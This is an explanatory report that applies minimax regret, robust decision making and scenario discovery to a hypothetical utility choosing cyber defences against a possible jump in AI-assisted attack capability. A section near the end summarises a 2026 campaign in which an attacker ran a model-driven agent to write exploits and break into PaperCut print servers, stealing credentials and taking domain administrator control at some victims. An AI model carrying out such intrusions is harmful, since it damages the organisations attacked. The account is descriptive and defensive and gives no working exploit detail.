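| Wait | 0.6 | 10.6 | 22.6 | 22.6 | 37.2 |
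| Basics | 0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 21.6 |
| Everything now | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 14.6 |
| Triggered | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 18.6 |

A board using minimax regret would choose Triggered, whose largest regret is £4.0m. A board that looked only at the largest total cost would choose Everything now, which never costs more than £14.6m. The choices differ because the Everything now plan wastes £8m in the slow future. That waste counts as regret, but it doesn't affect the worst-case rule, because the plan's total in the slow future is still below what the other plans cost in the jump future.

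The figures for Triggered are based on the utility noticing a jump on the day it happens. If it takes three months to notice, the plan costs another £1.5m in the jump future and its largest regret rises to £5.5m. Triggered keeps its lead over Basics unless the utility takes more than six months to notice. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that began in September 2026 became public in late November, so a delay of two or three months is realistic.

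Comparing plans by regret favours heavier spending when spending too little costs much more than spending too much. Rennels and colleagues found this in climate policy, where emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best policy allowed produced, on average, four times as much regret as emitting that much less. Their minimax-regret policy ends net emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than a policy that treats all 100 models as equally likely. The utility faces a similar imbalance, since waiting can cost £22.6m more than necessary and buying everything can cost £8m more.

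The board should look at each plan's regret in every future as well as its maximum regret. *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future* (Wiest, Nolzen et al., 2025) compared uses for Switzerland's plant and animal waste across 1,000 scenarios. Turning the waste into hydrogen had the second-lowest maximum regret, at 593 million Swiss francs a year against 562 million for the best plan, but its average regret was more than four times the best plan's. The choice between Basics and Triggered is a milder version of this problem. Basics does at least as well as Triggered in two of the three futures, and Triggered has the lower maximum regret only because of the jump.

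### What the board would have to believe

A director who is willing to put probabilities on the futures can compare the plans by expected cost. Triggered costs £7m less than Everything now in the slow future, £1m more in the steady one and £4m more in the jump. So Triggered has the lower expected cost if seven times the probability of "slow" exceeds the probability of "steady" plus four times that of "jump". Basics has a lower expected cost than Triggered if "slow" is more than three times as likely as "jump".

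Suppose the director gives some probability to the slow future and splits the rest equally between the other two. Everything now is the cheapest plan if "slow" is less than about 26 per cent likely, Triggered is cheapest from there to 60 per cent, and Basics is cheapest above 60 per cent. This may help a divided board, because members who disagree about the exact probability may all fall inside the same band. If their estimates fall on both sides of 60 per cent, they know that the disagreement affects which plan is cheapest.

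As Wiest and colleagues point out, expected regret is expected cost minus an amount that is the same for every plan, so both measures rank the plans in the same order. Using regret makes a difference only when the planner compares plans by their largest regret.

The Gordon and Loeb ceiling also depends on these beliefs. In the slow future the utility would lose £7.2m if it did nothing, and 37 per cent of that is about £2.7m, which is too little even for the £3m basics. In the jump future the ceiling is nearly £14m, which is enough for everything. Yet the basics are worth buying in the slow future, because they cut the total cost from £7.2m to £6.6m. The ceiling fails there because Gordon and Loeb assume that a company can buy security in small amounts, and the utility's basics come as a single package.

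### Adding a plan that nobody buys

Before the board votes, a broker offers insurance. For a premium of £9m, the insurer will pay a fixed £22m if attackers gain the capability within the first twelve months. The utility would buy the basics as well. The total cost would be £15.6m in the slow future, £24.6m in the steady one and £8.6m in the jump, when the policy pays out.

The policy's largest regret is £10m, in the steady future, so the board will not choose it. But adding it to the options lowers the best achievable total in the jump future from £14.6m to £8.6m, which raises every other plan's regret there by £6m.

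| Plan | Slow | Steady | Jump | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.6 | 10.6 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| Basics | 0 | 1.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Everything now | 8.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Triggered | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Insurance | 9.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The "everything now" plan has the lowest maximum regret, £8.0m. The utility would commit £11m at the start instead of £4m because the comparison included a policy that it rejected.

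Comparing the plans two at a time is worse, because the board's preferences then run in a circle. It prefers Insurance to Triggered (largest regrets of £9m and £10m), Triggered to Everything now (£4m and £7m), and Everything now to Insurance (£6m and £10m). A chair who held a knockout contest could make any of the three plans win by choosing the order of the votes. Anderson and Zachary construct a similar circle. The board should therefore score all the plans at once.

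They also prove that an interested party can exploit the rule. If a plan is strictly the cheapest in at least one future, somebody can always invent an extra option that makes that plan the minimax-regret choice. The contractor selling the second layer would gain from the broker's offer without having to argue for its own product. But an invented option may have to be implausibly good to work. To move the choice to Basics, it would have to bring the utility's total in the slow future below £0.6m, when ordinary attacks alone cost £7.2m. The danger is still a practical one, because Britain's National Grid has used a form of minimax regret each year to help decide which electricity network projects to start, and firms may have a financial interest in such decisions.

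### Chernoff's objection and the replies

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this problem in 1954. He described a rule that picks the third of four strategies, but picks the second once the fourth becomes unavailable. He thought an undesirable strategy should not affect the choice among the others. Decision theorists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Chernoff considered breaking it a very serious fault.

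Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, replies that Chernoff stated an intuition and gave no argument for it. The economist Amartya Sen had argued in 1993 that obeying an axiom is not enough to make a rule good, and that the context of the decision matters. Manski's test is whether breaking the axiom leads to worse results. If the minimax-regret choice is unique, breaking the axiom never leads the planner to a dominated plan. A plan is dominated if another does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. After the broker's visit, for example, the utility's board would choose Everything now, which is a reasonable plan and the cheapest of the original four in two futures.

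Another reply replaces Chernoff's requirement with a weaker one. The economist Jörg Stoye listed eight axioms that together imply minimax regret. Under one of them, a new option can change the choice among the old ones only if it is strictly better than all of them in some future. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on the same idea under the name "independence of never strictly optimal alternatives". *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that minimax regret is therefore immune to decoys, the clearly inferior products that a shop displays to make another product look good. For example, if a second contractor offered the utility the same second layer for £10m, the utility's choice would not change.

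These replies show that the rule is coherent, but the board would still find it hard to explain to a regulator why an insurance policy it rejected led it to commit another £7m. Anderson and Zachary prove that any smooth rule based on regrets that satisfies Chernoff's requirement is equivalent to minimising expected cost with some set of probabilities. The board must therefore either accept some dependence on the list of plans or supply at least some information about probabilities.

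The board may need to agree on only one thing about the probabilities, that a jump is no more likely than a steady arrival. It can then find each plan's worst expected regret under any probabilities that fit this ranking, and choose the plan for which that figure is smallest. Anderson and Zachary recommend partial rankings of this kind. With insurance on the list, the worst expected regrets are £5.5m for Triggered, £7.0m for Basics, £8.0m for Everything now and £10.0m for Insurance, so the board returns to Triggered. After two jumps in 2026, however, some directors might reject the ranking.

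Alternatively, the board can measure each plan against the median plan in each future instead of the best one. A single extreme option then has much less influence, and in the utility's case Triggered comes out best with or without the insurance. Anderson and Zachary's proof that a rule can be gamed does not apply to this version, but that does not show that the median rule is safe.

The simplest safeguard is to settle the list of plans before calculating any regrets. If the policy is for sale and the utility could afford it, the extra regret is real, because the utility could have limited its loss to £8.6m. If no insurer would sell it, the policy should not be on the list.

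### Rival rules

Other rules don't depend on the list, but each has its own drawback. The table shows what the board would choose under each rule, using a loss limit of £20m where the rule needs one.

| Rule | What the board must supply | Choice among the four plans | Choice with insurance added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Nothing beyond the lists | Triggered | Everything now |
| Maximin (smallest worst-case cost) | Nothing beyond the lists | Everything now | Everything now |
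| Equal weights | Agreement that the futures count equally | Triggered | Triggered |
| Satisficing | A limit on the total cost | Triggered or Everything now | Triggered or Everything now |
| Info-gap | A limit and a best guess of the arrival date | Triggered or Everything now | Triggered or Everything now |

Wald's maximin rule here picks the plan with the smallest worst-case total. A plan's worst-case total does not depend on the other plans, so adding or removing a plan never changes the order of the rest. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) contrasts this with a regret minimiser who is indifferent between three actions but prefers one of the remaining two when one is removed. Maximin's drawback is the pessimism that Savage criticised. Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely futures. Minimax regret produced an average cost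 of 0.329, and maximin produced 0.343, about 4 per cent higher. This is only mild support for regret, because real planning problems are not random.

An analyst who doesn't know how likely each future is can give them equal weights, as if all were equally likely. Triggered then costs an average of £13.9m, while Basics and Everything now both average £14.6m. But the result depends on how the analyst divides the futures. Suppose the analyst adds a second kind of jump, arriving at the end of month 3. Jumps then carry half the total weight, and Everything now beats Triggered, with an average cost of £15.0m against £15.1m. Minimax regret is steadier here, since the extra future leaves Triggered's largest regret at £4.0m and Triggered still wins.

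The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for choosing something good enough instead of the best. RDM does a version of this when it searches for a plan that performs acceptably in most futures. The utility might decide that it can absorb £20m over three years without raising its prices. Wait meets that limit in one future, Basics in two, and Triggered and Everything now in all three. Adding another plan to the comparison cannot change these counts, and directors usually find a limit easier to discuss than a regret. But the results depend heavily on the limit. At £16m only Everything now passes in every future, and at £10m it passes in none. That is acceptable if the limit comes from a real constraint, such as a borrowing agreement or a cash reserve. If somebody picked a round number, the board has unknowingly let an arbitrary figure determine its choice of plan.

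Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, measures how wrong a planner's best guess could be before a plan breaks a set limit. Suppose the limit is £20m and the utility's best guess is that the capability arrives in month 18. Basics costs £24.6m in total, minus £0.5m for each month before the capability arrives, so it stays under £20m if the capability arrives after about month 9. The guess could therefore be nearly nine months too late before Basics broke the limit. Triggered and Everything now stay under £20m whenever the capability arrives.

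The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised this method severely. The calculation works outwards from the guess and stops at the first failure, so it doesn't show how a plan performs further away. Under deep uncertainty the guess may be badly wrong, in which case there is no reason to focus on the region near it. If the utility's guess had been month 12, Basics would have tolerated an error of less than three months, even with the same plan and attackers. Sniedovich also showed that info-gap's robustness test is a form of Wald's maximin, not the new theory its supporters described. The method is still useful when engineers have a decent estimate and want to know their margin of error, but it is poorly suited to a guess about when the next capability jump will come.

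Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, listed eight desirable properties of a decision rule and noted that none of the commonly used rules had them all.

### Splitting the difference

All these comparisons assume that the board must choose one plan for the whole company. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, points out that a planner can sometimes treat parts of a population differently, and that minimax regret then favours a mixture. With two options, the share that gets the second is the largest possible gain from switching to it, divided by the sum of that gain and the largest possible gain from switching to the first.

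The utility could lose at most £7m by choosing Basics over Everything now, and at most £8m by doing the opposite. Manski's formula would therefore give the second layer to 7/15 of the company's sites, or about 47 per cent. This reduces the largest regret to £3.7m, which is lower than Triggered's £4.0m. The calculation suits medical treatment, one of Manski's main applications, better than cyber defence, because attackers look for the weaker sites. If the control systems connect to one another, protecting half of them could prevent much less than half of the loss. The calculation might still work for water plants with no network between them.

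### Which futures belong on the list

The choice of futures can matter more than the choice of rule. If the board deletes the slow future, the Everything now plan is cheapest in both remaining futures and has no regret. If it deletes the jump, Basics and Triggered tie with a largest regret of £1m. Deleting the steady future changes nothing, because no plan has its largest regret there. Anderson and Zachary warn that a planner who uses minimax regret to avoid arbitrary probabilities may end up with an arbitrary choice of a few scenarios instead.

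Dominitz and Manski (2025) come to a similar view in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, which asks what it would mean for a machine to be more intelligent than people at making decisions under uncertainty. They argue that it takes intelligence to draw up a realistic list of possible states of the world. A planner can fail at this by ruling out futures without good evidence, which they call "incredible certitude", or by ignoring evidence and treating almost anything as possible. They do not count faster calculation as intelligence, and they argue that decision theory gives no reason to call any one of expected cost, maximin or minimax regret more intelligent than the others.

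They doubt that today's machine-learning systems will be better than people at this, because more computing does not supply information that nobody has collected. Their detailed examples concern missing survey answers and the unobserved effects of medical treatments, which are thin evidence about how well AI could forecast attackers. They also accept that a future system might find an approach people cannot yet imagine. A utility could reasonably ask an AI system to suggest futures that its own staff have missed, but it should be more careful about letting the system delete any.

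A director would make the first mistake by leaving the jump off the list because the last three years were quiet. A director who insisted on including a future in which attackers defeat every defence tomorrow, despite the evidence on fully hardened targets, would come close to making the second. Even with a careful list, decision theory works only with futures that somebody has thought of, as Manski notes, so the utility cannot calculate its regret in any others.

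## Testing plans against many futures

The Triggered plan had the smallest maximum regret across three futures. In those futures the utility either got six months' warning or noticed the jump on the day it happened, and the contractor always delivered the second layer in six months. A real jump could depart from these assumptions, and RDM can test how the plan would perform if it did.

### The steps of the cycle

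Lempert and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The people affected by the decision agree on their goals, options and uncertainties, which are the lists that the utility has already written.
2. Analysts run a computer model once for each combination of the uncertain quantities. Each run shows how one plan performs in one future.
3. They search the results for whatever the bad runs have in common.
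4. They compare the cost of each possible repair with the number of futures it rescues, and start again with the repaired plan.

The model calculates what follows from each set of assumptions and does not have to forecast anything. The cycle ends when the parties can accept the remaining failures, of which there may be quite a few.

For example, RAND compared six alternatives with the Inland Empire water agency's 2005 plan, which aimed to increase groundwater use by 75 per cent and recycled water use by 600 per cent. Adopting all the early improvements at once would have removed nearly all of the 120 failing cases without any monitoring, but it was among the hardest options to carry out. The agency chose an easier programme and accepted the 25 failures it left. According to Lempert and colleagues, even customers who doubted climate change supported the result. They did not have to believe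 a climate forecast, because the analysis only tested whether the plan would still work if the weather turned dry.

### The utility's 48 futures

The board first has to decide what counts as failure. Suppose it chooses a regret of more than £3m, about the price of the basics. It then varies three quantities:

- The arrival month, when attackers gain the capability, is 6, 9 or 12.
- The warning time is six months, three months or none. A fourth value, minus three, means that the utility notices three months after the attackers have the capability.
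- The lead time for the second layer is 3, 6, 9 or 12 months. The retainer promises six, but the contractor may not be able to keep its promise if all its customers call in the same week.

That makes 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 futures. An order placed on the first day, before any rush, still takes six months, so Everything now costs £14.6m in all 48 and is always the cheapest plan. Triggered costs £15.6m plus £0.5m for every month between the capability's arrival and the day the second layer works. Its regret in millions of pounds is therefore:

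1.0 + 0.5 × gap, where gap = lead time − warning time (or zero if that is negative)

| Lead time | 6 months' warning | 3 months' warning | No warning | Noticed 3 months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 months | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| 12 months | 4.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 8.5 |

The arrival month makes no difference within this range, so each cell stands for three runs. Ten of the 16 cells, or 30 of the 48 runs, are above £3m. Triggered fails when the second layer starts working more than four months after attackers get the capability.

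As in the Inland Empire study, the number of failed runs is not a probability. It also depends on how much regret the board accepts. At a limit of £4m, only 18 runs would fail.

### Finding what the failures have in common

The pattern is easy to see in a table this small. RAND's terrorism insurance model had 17 uncertain quantities and thousands of runs, too many for anyone to find a pattern by eye. For models like that, analysts use a computer search called scenario discovery, most often with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) algorithm.

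PRIM starts with a "box" that contains every run. It then tests cutting a thin slice off the top or bottom of each quantity's range, such as the runs with the shortest lead times. It makes the cut that most increases the concentration of failures inside the box, and repeats the process until it meets a stopping rule, according to the documentation of TMIP-EMAT, a software toolkit for this kind of modelling. The analyst chooses how thin the slices are. Thin slices make the method "patient", because one bad cut removes only a small share of the runs.

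A box's density is the share of runs inside it that are failures, and its coverage is the share of all failures that are inside it. The table shows both for some boxes an analyst could draw around the utility's runs.

| Box | Runs inside | Failures inside | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 48 | 30 | 62.5% | 100% |
| Lead time of 9 months or more | 24 | 21 | 87.5% | 70% |
| Lead time of 6 months or more, warning of 3 or less | 27 | 24 | 89% | 80% |
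| Lead time of 9 months or more, warning of 3 or less | 18 | 18 | 100% | 60% |
| Gap of more than 4 months | 30 | 30 | 100% | 100% |

A smaller box usually has higher density and lower coverage. The board would be wrong to treat the fourth box as the whole danger, because 12 of the 30 failures lie outside it.

Real results can be harder to use. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to the widely used EMA Workbench software, gives an example in which 89 of 882 runs were of interest. The first box held 45 runs, all of interest, so its density was 100 per cent and its coverage about 51 per cent. But the box set limits on six quantities, and few boards could monitor that many at once.

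The last row of the utility's table is the only perfect one, and PRIM would not have found it from the original three columns. PRIM cuts each quantity separately, while the utility's failures depend on the difference between two of them. An analyst who understands why the plan fails can add that difference as a new column. Logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, would also have worked. CEVE 421/521's *Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery*, a set of university course notes, compares it with PRIM and decision trees, and lists as a weakness its assumption of a straight boundary between success and failure. The utility's boundary is a straight line running diagonally across the table, so the assumption holds here.

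### Shortening the gap

The failure condition tells the board which repairs to look for. The utility can get the second layer working sooner after it places the order, or it can place the order sooner. Three repairs would help:

- **Prompt notice.** Somebody has the job of watching for the signal, so the utility never notices late.
- **Firm delivery.** A second contractor or a penalty clause makes the six-month limit hold even in a rush.
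- **Early design.** The utility spends £1m of the £8m at the start on surveys and design, which cuts three months from the lead time.

| Repairs | Failing runs out of 48 |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Prompt notice | 27 |
| Firm delivery | 21 |
| Early design | 18 |
| Firm delivery and early design | 9 |
| All three | 0 |

Prompt notice of a capability jump does little by itself, because work ordered on the day of the jump still comes too late if it takes six months. Notice becomes valuable once the other repairs to the plan have shortened the lead time, so a board that tested the repairs one at a time might have rejected it.

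With all three repairs, the longest gap is three months and the largest regret is £2.5m. The utility could therefore spend up to £0.5m more on the watching and the tougher contract before any run crossed the limit. In the slow future, the utility never orders the second layer, so the £1m spent on early design is wasted and Triggered's regret doubles from £1m to £2m.

The utility could also reduce the extra loss from each month of the gap, for example by disconnecting its control systems from the office network until the second layer is ready. If that halved the loss to £0.25m a month, the plan could tolerate a gap of eight months.

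### Two larger studies

The Colorado River supplies water and power to nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's big dams, worked with seven states on a study published in 2012. They simulated the river month by month until 2060 in 23,508 futures, each combining a pattern of river flow with one of six levels of demand and one of two sets of operating rules. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, at least 1,000 feet above sea level.

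Scenario discovery showed that the lower part of the basin was in danger when both the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and there was an eight-year drought with flows below 13 million. These conditions had occurred in the historical record, so the states could take the danger seriously without first agreeing about climate change.

The analysts then tested plans in which a simulated manager checked two reservoirs' levels and the average flow over the past five years annually. When these fell below set values, the manager started the next project on a prioritised list. Carrying on as before led to high regret in dry futures, as did building everything in wet ones. The plans with annual checks were more balanced. Follow-up work showed that setting the values to trigger projects earlier reduced the number of futures in which goals for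 the river were missed, but widened the range of possible costs.

In many futures, none of the listed projects was enough, and the region would have needed bigger changes such as water markets. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) cites the drought's unexpected length and severity as evidence that the river's future is deeply uncertain.

The other study, *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016), tested different stocks of air-launched weapons for the US Department of Defense. A fast model matched weapons to targets in many thousands of possible twenty-year series of campaigns. Which stock held up best depended partly on the rules for replacing used weapons after each campaign. The study was a proof of concept, so it shows that the method can handle such a problem, but not that the Pentagon bought better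 weapons as a result.

The utility's plan also combines a set of purchases with a rule. Testing only the purchases would have missed the plan's main weakness, which comes from when the utility orders and how fast the contractor delivers.

### A threshold in an unknown place

In climate policy, the closest analogue of a capability jump is a threshold at an unknown level. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, imagined a village beside a clear lake. New businesses would make the village richer but pollute the lake, and above some level of pollution the water would suddenly turn cloudy, perhaps permanently. The paper compares three ways of choosing a robust plan against a precautionary plan and the plan with the highest expected benefit. The first way gives up some performance under the best guess to depend less on that guess. The second looks for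 plans that do acceptably over a wide range of futures, and the third keeps options open.

All three led to similar plans. Lempert and Collins concluded that a robust plan may be better than the optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different options. Triggered illustrates the second condition. If the utility had compared only Wait, Basics and Everything now, its largest regret would have been at least £7m.

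ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a teaching exercise, models the lake in a short program. Each year the lake keeps a fifth of its phosphorus and gains about 0.1 units from nature and L units from the village. With no other inputs, the concentration settles at (0.1 + L) / 0.8. Above the threshold, another 0.25 units return to the water each year.

Scientists believe the threshold is about 0.8, but it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. The best plan for a threshold of 0.8 starts with L = 0.31. If the threshold is actually 0.3, this plan turns the lake cloudy within a year. Even if the village then stopped polluting altogether, the lake would settle at (0.1 + 0.25) / 0.8, or about 0.44. That is still above the threshold, so the lake would stay cloudy.

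In this version, the "optimal" plan has a regret of 293 when the threshold is 0.3, while a very cautious plan that starts with L = 0.01 has a regret of only 8 when the threshold is 0.9. If those were the only two possibilities, the village should choose the "optimal" plan only if it thought the high threshold was at least 37 times as likely as the low one. The exercise did not fully reproduce the original paper and estimated the cautious plan's settings from a chart, so the exact ratio means little, but the imbalance between the two regrets is still useful.

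The utility's regrets are much less lopsided, at £22.6m for waiting and £8m for buying everything. But its problem is harder in one respect, because it has no control over when the jump comes and may learn nothing until afterwards. The village decides how fast it approaches the threshold, and its measurements improve as it gets closer.

### How the test can mislead

**Narrow ranges.** The utility's 48 runs are useful for finding Triggered's weak point, but not for choosing between the plans, because they only include arrivals between months 6 and 12, when buying early is always right. The Everything now plan passes all 48 without any regret, and Basics fails all 48. A board that relied on these results would buy everything at once, and would waste £8m if the capability never came. To choose a plan, the board needs runs that cover the whole range of arrival dates, up to five years.

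Widening the range can also make a plan fail only because the model stops too soon. Suppose the capability arrives in month 30, with six months' warning and delivery in six months. The layer is ready on time, but Triggered's regret is still £6m because the model stops in month 36, leaving the £8m layer only six months to pay for itself. Under this 36-month limit, Triggered fails in every future where the capability arrives after month 24. Extending the period to 60 months reduces its regret for an arrival in month 30 to £1m. Before repairing a plan, analysts should check that the model's boundaries are not causing the failure.

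All 48 runs assume that the second layer stops all of the extra £0.5m a month in losses from the new capability. If it stopped only half, the Everything now plan would cost £22.1m in the jump future and the Basics plan £21.6m, so the utility would do better without the second layer even in a jump. The layer has to stop slightly more than half of the extra loss to be worth buying, and nobody has tested it against the new capability, which does not exist yet. This assumption matters more than any of the three that the utility varied.

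In the grid, warning time and lead time vary independently. After a real jump, a short warning would probably coincide with long lead times, because every company caught unprepared would call the same few contractors. The bottom right corner of the regret table, which combines the two, therefore deserves more than a proportional share of attention.

One safeguard is to search for futures that would overturn the conclusion. An early RDM study compared carbon taxes alone with taxes plus subsidies for clean technology, using 1,611 futures and a model with 30 uncertain inputs. Its conclusion in favour of the combination rested on only six of those inputs. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to search the other 24 inputs for a future that contradicted the conclusion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. Such a search can only find futures that the model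 can produce, so it would not have helped a utility whose model assumed that the second layer always works.

### A version for a spreadsheet

The expensive part of RDM is usually the simulation model, which can put the method out of reach of smaller organisations. The utility's 48 futures need no special software, and someone who knows the figures could build the sheet in an afternoon:

1. Give each combination of arrival month, warning time and lead time its own row.
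2. Add a column for the gap, which is the lead time minus the warning time, or zero if that is negative.
3. Add a column for each plan's total cost in millions of pounds. With a as the arrival month, Wait costs 43.2 − a, Basics 24.6 − 0.5a, Everything now 14.6, and Triggered 15.6 + 0.5 × gap. These formulas work for arrivals from month 6 onwards, as long as the second layer is ready by month 36. The slow future needs a separate row.
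4. Subtract the lowest total in the row from Triggered's total to get its regret, and mark the row 1 if the regret exceeds the limit and 0 if it does not.
5. Sort by the mark and see which columns have similar values in the failing rows. Filter on a suspected condition and count the rows to get its density and coverage.
6. Change the plan, copy the sheet and count again.

The first column to add should be the share of the extra loss that the second layer stops. With three values for it, the sheet has 144 rows. Each new quantity multiplies the number of rows, so ten quantities with four values each would need 4^10, or 1,048,576, the most an Excel worksheet can hold. With more than five or six quantities, analysts test a sample of combinations spread across the ranges, using a package such as EMA Workbench.

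AI models can help with the programming. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 Instant plain-language descriptions of two planning problems, the lake and a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market. The model listed the goals, options and uncertainties of each problem and wrote a working simulation in Python. People had to check and correct both simulations over a few rounds. The lake is a standard exercise with public code, so success there proves little. The electricity problem was a better test because earlier studies had modelled it in different ways.

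A utility could use an AI model in the same way, but someone on its staff should work out a few rows by hand. An error in the Triggered formula would change the failure condition without making the sheet look wrong.

### Attempts in cyber defence and AI

No published study seems to have taken a cyber defence plan through the whole cycle. The model Ponnoly and colleagues outlined for cyber disasters is still a proposal.

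Military planners have gone further, and they also face opponents who want their plans to fail. *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed ways for the US Air Force to choose its future equipment when threats, technology and budgets are all uncertain. It judged methods for deep uncertainty the most suitable and singled out RDM. That report recommended the method, and the munitions study demonstrated it. The closest example of an RDM analysis of a hostile threat being considered in a real decision is terrorism insurance, but the analysts did not model how terrorists would respond to the policy.

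In AI governance, researchers have suggested building a common simulation that think tanks could adapt to their own plans. A shared model would save money for utilities, few of which could afford their own. But every organisation that used it would have the same omissions in its plans. If the model fixed a contractor's lead time at six months, every user would plan on that contractor arriving on time.

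## Choosing what to buy now whatever happens

The utility's second layer of defence is worth its £8m only if it stops more than half of the extra loss from a capability that nobody has seen. The board can spend part of its budget without estimating that share by first looking for measures that are worth having whether or not the capability arrives.

### The test for a no-regret measure

A no-regret measure leaves the defender better off in every future considered. To test one, the board compares total costs with and without the measure in each future, keeping everything else the same. The measure passes if even the smallest saving is positive. The Basics plan passes because, compared with Wait, it saves £0.6m in the slow future, £9.6m in the steady one and £15.6m in the jump.

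Basics still has a regret of £7.0m in the jump because Everything now does much better. The no-regret test compares Basics only with buying nothing, so a "no-regret" measure can have a large regret and may be far from enough.

Suppose a measure costs c, saves s a month before the capability reaches attackers and S a month afterwards. If the capability arrives in month a of a planning period of T months, the net gain is:

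s × a + S × (T − a) − c

A measure's gain changes linearly with the arrival month, so it is smallest at one end of the range. The board has to check only two cases, a capability that arrives at once and one that never arrives. Most measures save more per month after the capability arrives, so their gain is smallest if it never does. These measures pass if their savings against the attacks the utility already suffers, s × T, exceed their cost, c. The basics pass because they save 36 × £0.1m, or £3.6m, and cost £3m.

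A few measures work against today's attackers but could fail against later ones. Alarms that look for clumsy hacking software may be one example, since Martin reported an NCSC warning that later AI attack tools may put stealth first.

The cost has to include staff time and side effects. In the slow future, the basics save £0.6m more than their £3m cost, or £200,000 a year. They would cost more than they save if they took up more than £200,000 a year of engineers' time not counted in the £3m, if they took more than six months to install, or if the utility did the work badly and got less than 83 per cent of the expected savings.

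Planners often skip this calculation. Wiest and colleagues found studies of energy systems that called some options "no-regret" or "low-regret" without calculating any regret. Their own calculation also identified the opposite, a "must-avoid" option, which was Switzerland's present use of its waste, mostly for heating. In every scenario, it cost at least 1,454 million Swiss francs a year more than the best strategy. Wait is the utility's must-avoid option. Its regret in the slow future is only £0.6m, but Basics does better in every future, so directors who disagree about dates can still agree to drop Wait.

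A low-regret measure fails the test by a small amount. The board has to decide how small, and here it uses £1m, the regret that Triggered already has in the slow future. A measure that could waste more than £1m is classed as a bet.

### What governments advised in 2026

In May, the NCSC warned in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* that it expected AI to expose decades of neglected flaws and software makers to release a rush of fixes. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC told organisations to start with systems that can be reached from the internet.

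In a joint statement on 22 June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) called for actions that were "not new, but are now urgent". The security firm IOActive (2026) lists them as reducing the attack surface (the parts of a network an attacker can reach), speeding up patching, dealing with legacy systems, strengthening identity and access controls, and preparing for incidents.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes the NCSC's advice of 1 December, which followed the Zero Energy results and sets similar priorities. The NCSC advises organisations to start with systems connected to the internet, disconnecting any that do not need to be online and patching the others "within hours (rather than days)". Next, they should replace or remove old systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and assume until then that an attacker may already be inside. Finally, they should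 strengthen the rest of the network with better logins, tested backups and rehearsed responses.

The NCSC thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks, mainly those that fall short of its published standards. It expects open models to reach similar ability during 2027 and says a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. But it says the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

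### The PaperCut campaign

An attack in 2026 on PaperCut's software, which organisations use to track and charge for printing, gives a rough check on this advice. In August attackers found two flaws that let an outsider get past the login and run commands on the print server. PaperCut released emergency patches on 27 August, according to SC Media.

GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes what one attacker, probably a Russian speaker, did next. GreyNoise runs sensors that attract hackers and record what they do. On 31 August the attacker began using a DeepSeek model to write exploits and test them on a private copy of the software. The model ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model carry out tasks on a computer. The attacker started with an empty folder and broke into a real victim just under four hours later. Two hours after that, the attacker had a domain administrator account,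 which controls all the Windows accounts and computers in an organisation. Once hundreds of AI agents were at work, they broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

GreyNoise counted 440 compromised servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The agents collected login details from 280 of the servers and deeper system secrets from 147. They gained domain administrator rights at only 12 organisations. Thirteen of the servers belonged to manufacturers, industrial firms, energy companies and utilities. The agents took login details from seven of these and system secrets from three, but did not gain full control of any.

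The low count of 12 does not show that good defences stopped the agents everywhere else, because the attacker did not follow up every break-in and left some victims untouched for days. Where the agents did gain full control, they needed between five and 144 minutes. The count also leaves out every organisation that the agents tried and failed to enter, except for at least one that a web firewall protected. GreyNoise sells security products, but its description of how the agents moved supports its conclusion that traditional hardening still helps.

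### The five parts of the basics

The utility's £3m package has five parts. The figures below, in millions of pounds, are invented, like the rest of the example, and assume that the savings can be added together.

| Part | Cost | Monthly saving now | Monthly saving after the capability arrives | Net gain, slow | Net gain, jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory, and taking systems off the internet | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.15 | +0.78 | +4.38 |
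| Phishing-resistant login | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | +0.58 | +2.08 |
| Tested offline backups | 0.4 | 0.015 | 0.07 | +0.14 | +1.79 |
| Faster patching | 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.20 | −0.48 | +4.92 |
| Retiring unsupported systems | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.10 | −0.42 | +2.43 |
| Whole package | 3.0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | +0.60 | +15.60 |

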